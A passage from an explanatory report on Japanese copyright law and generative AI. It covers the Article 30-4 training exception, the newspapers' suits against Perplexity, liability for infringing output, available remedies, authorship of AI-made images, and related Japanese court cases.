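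The newspaper must also show that its product is a database organised for analysis. In Ueno's view, an ordinary article archive does not qualify just because the publisher offers a data-analysis licence for it. If the database qualifies, the newspaper could ask a court to stop the collection before the developer has copied the whole database. A freelance writer who kept the copyright in one of the articles could not use this argument to stop the developer from copying it.

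The Agency blurred this distinction in its July 2024 checklist and guidance. It told rights holders that they could legally prevent unauthorised training on their works by having them included in a collection sold as a training database. Ueno objects that, under the subcommittee's reasoning, the owner of an individual work still can't use that work's copyright to forbid the training. This is a serious flaw in a guide for non-lawyers, because an illustrator could pay to join such a database without gaining any new right over their drawings.

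The subcommittee wanted publishers to tell developers which databases are on sale or planned, and AI companies to publish the names of their crawlers so that websites could block them.

The Japan Association of New Economy had welcomed the draft, but Ota and Sasaki report that in June 2025 the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association called for the law to recognise opt-outs through tools such as robots.txt. It also complained that users who are satisfied with an AI answer never visit the newspaper's site.

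### Pirated copies and payment

Article 30-4 does not require that works come from a lawful source. Ota and Sasaki conclude that it can cover analysis of pirated CDs, or of works a developer accessed by bypassing a paywall, although other laws on computer access and commercial data might still apply. American law may be stricter. They cite *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a US court accepted AI training on books as fair use but did not excuse Anthropic's download of more than seven million books from pirate sites to build a permanent library.

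The subcommittee did not exclude all infringing copies, reasoning that a developer collecting data from the web often can't tell whether the owner authorised a particular copy. The infringing material ranges from whole comics on pirate sites to social media posts that quote slightly too much.

It was much stricter about developers who know that a site carries pirated material, and said they should refrain from collecting data there. Traffic from their crawlers could also bring the site advertising income. The main legal consequence of knowing about the piracy comes later, when a court is more likely to hold the developer responsible if the resulting model produces infringing output. Some members would have gone further and counted actual knowledge, or a careless failure to notice the piracy, towards the proviso. On the main view, a developer could knowingly train on pirated novels and still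 rely on Article 30-4, as long as it had no enjoyment purpose and did not otherwise trigger the proviso.

The subcommittee also rejected adding a compensation scheme to the Copyright Act. Article 30-4 is based on the premise that data analysis does not normally harm the interests that copyright protects, so members found it hard to explain in theory why developers should owe compensation. They suggested looking outside copyright law for ways to encourage payment through the market.

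That reasoning follows from the 2018 law, but licensing has weakened its assumption. The subcommittee mentioned that the German publisher Axel Springer had licensed articles to OpenAI for training and for AI-written summaries. Once developers pay for training data, free copying can cost an owner a sale. In a joint statement in October 2025, the Japan Cartoonists Association demanded permission, transparency about training data and fair payment. Ota and Sasaki also think the balance could be reconsidered in favour of rights holders.

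### The newspapers' suits against Perplexity

Three Japanese newspaper groups sued the American company Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court in August 2025. Perplexity's search service collects material from the web and writes an answer, so the cases concern something closer to RAG than to model training.

The Yomiuri group sued first, on 7 August. The Star's *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles* (2025) reports that the group asked the court to stop Perplexity from using its articles and to award about 2.17 billion yen. According to Ota and Sasaki, the claim covers 119,467 articles at 16,500 yen each. That comes to about 1.97 billion yen, and the remaining 10% is probably for legal costs. Yomiuri alleges that Perplexity copied and transmitted its articles without authorisation, and that it lost advertising income as a result.

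Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun jointly sued Perplexity on 26 August. They want an injunction and 2.2 billion yen each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Japan News Outlets Sue Perplexity for Copyright Breach* (2025). They allege that Perplexity ignored their robots.txt files and used articles that Nikkei had reserved for paying subscribers. They also say it damaged their reputations by naming them as sources for incorrect answers, which they claim is unfair competition.

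On the subcommittee's reasoning, the newspapers would not win the case on the robots.txt files alone. Their stronger argument is probably that Perplexity copied articles to reproduce their expression in its answers. If the court agrees, Article 30-4 would not apply, and Perplexity would have to show that its use was minor and incidental under Article 47-5 or find another defence. The court could still apply Japanese copyright law even though Perplexity is based in the United States. The subcommittee thought Japanese law was more likely to apply when a service sends answers containing existing works to users in Japan.

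Perplexity disputes the claims in both cases, according to two AI-generated entries from May 2026 in the OECD's incident database, *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026) and *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the Nikkei and Asahi case as ongoing in its case tracker entry, *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

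The subcommittee planned to revisit the General Understanding as court cases accumulated, technology developed and other countries set their own rules. In December 2025, Ota and Sasaki were still using the March 2024 text. A judgment on Perplexity's answers would give the Agency a reason to review the passages on RAG, where developers have the least guidance on how much of a work they may show.

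## AI outputs: infringement, liability and ownership

Article 30-4 can make training a model lawful, but it doesn't excuse infringing output. Generating an image can mean copying an existing work, and posting the image online can mean transmitting that work to the public. The subcommittee applied the same test to AI output as to human work: an output infringes copyright if it is similar to an existing work and depends on it, unless an exception applies.

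Similarity means that people can directly perceive the essential features of the older work's expression in the new one. The Supreme Court set this standard in 2001, and shared facts, ideas or commonplace details don't meet it. Dependence means that the new work derives from the older one, so if two artists independently draw the same picture, neither infringes.

### An image that resembles an illustration

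Suppose an illustrator has published a drawing of a fox in a patched coat, carrying a lantern across a rope bridge. A café owner uses an image generator to make a poster that also shows a fox on a bridge. The pictures aren't similar in the legal sense if they share only their subject and a watercolour look. A court would probably find similarity if the poster repeats the pattern of patches, the fox's pose and the arrangement of the scene. To decide dependence, it would then consider what the café owner knew and what the developer used for training.

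If the owner knew the drawing and generated a picture that shares its expression, for example by uploading the drawing to the generator or typing its title, the poster depends on the drawing. The illustrator doesn't need a record of the prompt, because a court can infer that the owner knew the drawing if the owner had a chance to see it and the two pictures are very similar.

Umebayashi (2026), in *肖像画をChatGPTに読み込ませて出力→加工して納品 委託先による著作権侵害で、小学館「サライ.jp」が謝罪*, reports that a freelance illustrator working for the magazine site Sarai.jp fed ChatGPT a portrait displayed at Okayama Castle, without the rights holder's permission, then retouched the result and delivered it. On 18 September 2026, the site's publisher, Shogakukan, apologised for copyright infringement.

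The owner may never have seen the drawing, even though the developer trained the model on it. The subcommittee thought courts would normally presume dependence here too, because training gave the system access to the drawing. Tamura Yoshiyuki, a copyright scholar, similarly argues in his slides *AIと著作権* (2024) that someone who photocopies a whole book without looking inside still depends on its illustrations.

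Unlike a photocopier, which reproduces every page, a model usually turns its training works into numerical parameters. Ueno recounts that a government committee had discussed this difference by 2017. Some thought that a model which keeps only abstract fragments uses ideas, and that treating access to a work as enough to show dependence would weaken the defence of independent creation. Others feared that if AI use always ruled out dependence, people could copy works through AI or falsely claim to have used it. The presumption addresses that fear without requiring the illustrator to prove what the model's parameters contain.

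If the owner didn't know the drawing and the developer didn't train on it, the resemblance is a coincidence and the poster doesn't infringe. That may be hard to prove, because a court may infer dependence when two pictures are very alike. The owner would then want evidence that the drawing wasn't in the training data. A court can sometimes order the developer to produce its records. Otherwise, developers have no legal duty to disclose their training data, according to Inoue, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide by lawyers at TMI Associates.

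### Technical safeguards

The owner can try to rebut the presumption of dependence by showing that the system could not output the original expression of the works it was trained on. The subcommittee's examples of supporting evidence are a filter that blocks such output and a reasoned explanation of why the system as a whole wouldn't produce it. If a court accepts the argument, it may find no dependence even though the developer trained on the drawing.

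In a footnote, the subcommittee recorded a dissenting opinion that safeguards can't undo the model's earlier access to the drawing and show only that the owner was not negligent. On that view, the illustrator can't claim damages but can still make the owner take the poster down. If the safeguards instead rule out dependence, there is no infringement and the poster can stay up.

The defence looks hard to use. The owner would have to argue that the system couldn't produce the drawing's expression, even though the poster seems to contain it. Ueno says more study is needed on when a court could deny dependence.

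### Who is liable

The subcommittee treated AI as a tool, so the person who uses it is liable by default if its output infringes copyright. But Japanese courts sometimes hold a company responsible for copying that its customers physically carry out, and they could do the same with an AI developer or provider.

The subcommittee thought a company was more likely to be liable if its system often produced infringing output, if the company knew that close copies were likely and did nothing to prevent them, or if it knowingly used pirated training data. Preventive measures would make liability less likely. A company whose system seldom infringes would probably not be liable just because a user deliberately prompted the system for a copy.

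Two opinions in the footnotes could expose companies to further liability. One was that a company might itself be the party that physically generates the image, in which case its safeguards wouldn't protect it. The other was that a company could be jointly liable for helping a user infringe, even if a court didn't treat the company as the infringer.

OpenAI says users are responsible when output infringes someone's rights. The lawyer Nakano Masashi, in *AIによるイラスト／キャラクター生成の著作権法上の問題点* (2026), says this position became widely known in March 2025, when images in the style of Studio Ghibli were spreading online. The position fits the default rule, but OpenAI's terms of service can't bind an illustrator who never agreed to them. In *生成AI による著作権侵害の一考察* (2025), Wu Nan of Nihon University draws on a Chinese case about AI images of the superhero Ultraman to argue that providers should be liable if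 they neglect their duty of care.

Aniplex, Bandai Namco and other Japanese publishers demanded an end to unauthorised training of OpenAI's video model Sora 2, according to a headline that accompanies Zotomayor's *Japan’s legal experts think AI-generated images can qualify as copyrighted works*. They acted through CODA, a Japanese anti-piracy association.

On the subcommittee's reasoning, the publishers might have a stronger case against the videos than against the training. Article 30-4 gives developers a broad defence for training, and Japanese law is more likely to cover videos sent to users in Japan than copying on servers abroad. If Sora 2 often produced recognisable characters, that would also support holding OpenAI liable alongside its users.

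### What a court can order

The orders available against an infringer depend on fault:

- An injunction requires neither intent nor negligence.
- A court may order an infringer without fault to hand over an unjust gain, such as a reasonable licence fee.
- Damages require intent or negligence.
- Criminal penalties require intent.

These rules soften the presumption of dependence. A café owner who had never seen the drawing and was not negligent might have to remove the poster, destroy the copies and pay a licence fee, but would not owe damages or face punishment. An owner who kept the poster up after the illustrator complained would have a much weaker claim of innocence.

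Courts judge the generation of an image separately from its use. The private copying exception could cover a café owner generating an image at home for personal enjoyment, but it wouldn't cover posting the same image on the café's website.

By early 2026, the Osaka District Court had convicted a man who sold pirated DVDs of black-and-white films that he had colourised. CODA's *Copyright Infringement Selling of Pirated DVDs of Classic Black-and-White Films Found Guilty* describes this as Japan's first criminal conviction for copyright infringement involving AI. The court imposed a suspended 18-month sentence and a fine of 500,000 yen. The case hardly tests the subcommittee's views, because selling unauthorised copies of whole films infringes copyright whether or not AI is involved.

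If a company is liable for infringing output, the illustrator could ask a court to order the company to block certain prompts or filter out images that resemble the drawing. Some members warned that claimants would struggle to specify such measures precisely enough for a lawsuit.

The illustrator could also ask for the drawing to be removed from a training set that the developer is likely to use again. This applies if either the training itself infringed copyright or the developer is liable for infringing output. Removal affects only future training. The subcommittee thought courts would not normally order a developer to remove one work's influence from a finished model, because this may not be technically possible and retraining could cost as much as the original training.

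Courts would also normally refuse to order the destruction of a trained model. The Copyright Act allows the destruction of things that constitute the infringement, things made by infringing, and equipment used exclusively to infringe. In the subcommittee's view, a model is usually not a copy of its training works and can produce plenty of material that doesn't resemble them. It therefore falls outside all three categories, even if the developer infringed copyright during training.

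If a model is highly likely to produce output similar to its training works, however, a court could find that those works' expression remains in the model, treat the model itself as a copy and order its destruction. This is most likely when a developer trained the model with an enjoyment purpose, for example by deliberately overfitting it. The subcommittee didn't say how high the probability must be, or whether to measure it with ordinary prompts or with prompts designed to extract copies. The choice of prompts matters a lot to developers, because a model that rarely copies in normal use might do so often when someone tries to make it.

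### When copyright protects AI output

An AI system can't be an author under Japanese law, but a person who uses AI as a tool can be. According to the Japan Copyright Office, the person needs both a creative intention and a creative contribution. A simple prompt such as "Draw a cat" is not enough. The subcommittee listed several kinds of contribution for courts to weigh together:

| What the person does | What can count | What doesn't count by itself |
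|---|---|---|
| Gives instructions | Details that specify creative expression | Length, if the instructions contain only ideas |
| Makes repeated attempts | Checking the results and revising the instructions | A large number of attempts |
| Selects from the results | Selection as part of a wider creative process | Simply picking one |
| Edits the result | Creative additions and changes | Edits that add no creative expression |

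Copyright normally protects creative edits, but they don't extend protection to the rest of the image. Likewise, a comic artist who draws the characters and generates the backgrounds keeps the copyright in the characters, even if nobody holds copyright in the backgrounds. Holding copyright in an output is no defence to infringement, so the café owner could put enough creative work into the poster to hold copyright in part of it and still infringe the illustrator's copyright.

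The factors mostly concern how much the person controls the result. Tamura's *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題* (2025) cites for comparison a 1984 case about long-tailed fowl, in which the Kochi District Court remarked that a beautiful bird was not a copyright work even though its owner had produced it through breeding and special care. A user who types a few words and waits for a good picture is in a similar position to the breeder.

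Foreign authorities have disagreed about whether prompts give users enough control to count as authors. According to the Cabinet Office's 2024 intellectual property report, a Beijing court ruled in November 2023 that copyright protected an image made with Stable Diffusion, because the user's repeated adjustments reflected aesthetic choices. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office's review board refused to register an image that took more than 600 prompts, because Midjourney, the image generator, doesn't interpret prompts as specific instructions for a particular result. This is a serious objection to counting prompts as authorship, although it is weaker for tools that follow instructions closely.

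### Disputes over copied AI images

On 20 November 2025, police in Chiba, near Tokyo, referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors for allegedly using someone else's AI-generated image on the cover of a book he sold. They recommended strict punishment. Zotomayor reports that the image's creator made it with Stable Diffusion in August 2024 and told police that he had used more than 20,000 prompts, including detailed instructions and revisions.

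Under the subcommittee's factors, the revisions matter more than the total. Fukui Kensaku, a lawyer who sat on the subcommittee, said the crucial question was whether the person could specifically anticipate the result when giving instructions. The police considered the images protected works, although the OECD's *First Copyright Violation Case Involving AI-Generated Images in Japan* (2025) says authorities "determined" that they were. Inoue and colleagues write in their 2026 guide that no Japanese court has yet ruled on copyright in AI output.

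A civil case in Osaka may produce such a ruling. Sai, a company that sells AI-generated pictures of hair models, is suing a hair salon in Chiba Prefecture for 26 million yen. Kansai TV's *「人類皆殺しにしかねない」元開発者が警鐘のAI “AI著作物”で前例なき裁判 文学賞も席巻 突きつけられた深刻な問い*, broadcast on 16 September 2026, reports that Sai accuses the salon of reworking its images with AI and posting the results. The salon replies that the images it generated are similar by coincidence, and that Sai has no copyright in AI-made pictures anyway. *Japanese AI-image copyright fight could bring first court test of human creativity* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reports that what appears to be the same dispute is before courts in both Tokyo and Osaka.

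The salon's first defence concerns dependence, but the salon can hardly call the resemblance a coincidence if it uploaded Sai's pictures to an image generator. Its second defence could defeat the copyright claim even if the salon did upload them. Sai's head told Kansai TV that his prompts specified the picture's purpose and mood, the model's age, origin and sex, and the hair colour. Those instructions look more like ideas than expression, so Sai probably needs evidence that Sai refined the pictures in more specific ways.

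If Sai has no copyright, it might still claim that the salon unlawfully harmed its business. A 2011 Supreme Court judgment makes such claims difficult because the claimant generally has to show harm to a legally protected interest other than the benefit of exploiting the work.

In September 2026, the voice actor Tsuda Kenjiro won a case outside copyright law against a TikTok account that had used an AI voice resembling his in more than 180 videos. The account's operator argued that the voice only sounded like Tsuda's. *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that the Tokyo District Court recognised a right to one's voice for the first time in Japan and found that the use infringed Tsuda's publicity rights, which protect the commercial appeal of a person's identity. The court dismissed his demand for deletion of the videos because the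 account had already closed.

The subcommittee had left the use of actors' voices for later study, and the ruling addresses part of that question. It probably won't help illustrators whose style others imitate, because the judge treated a voice, like a portrait, as a symbol of an individual's personality.
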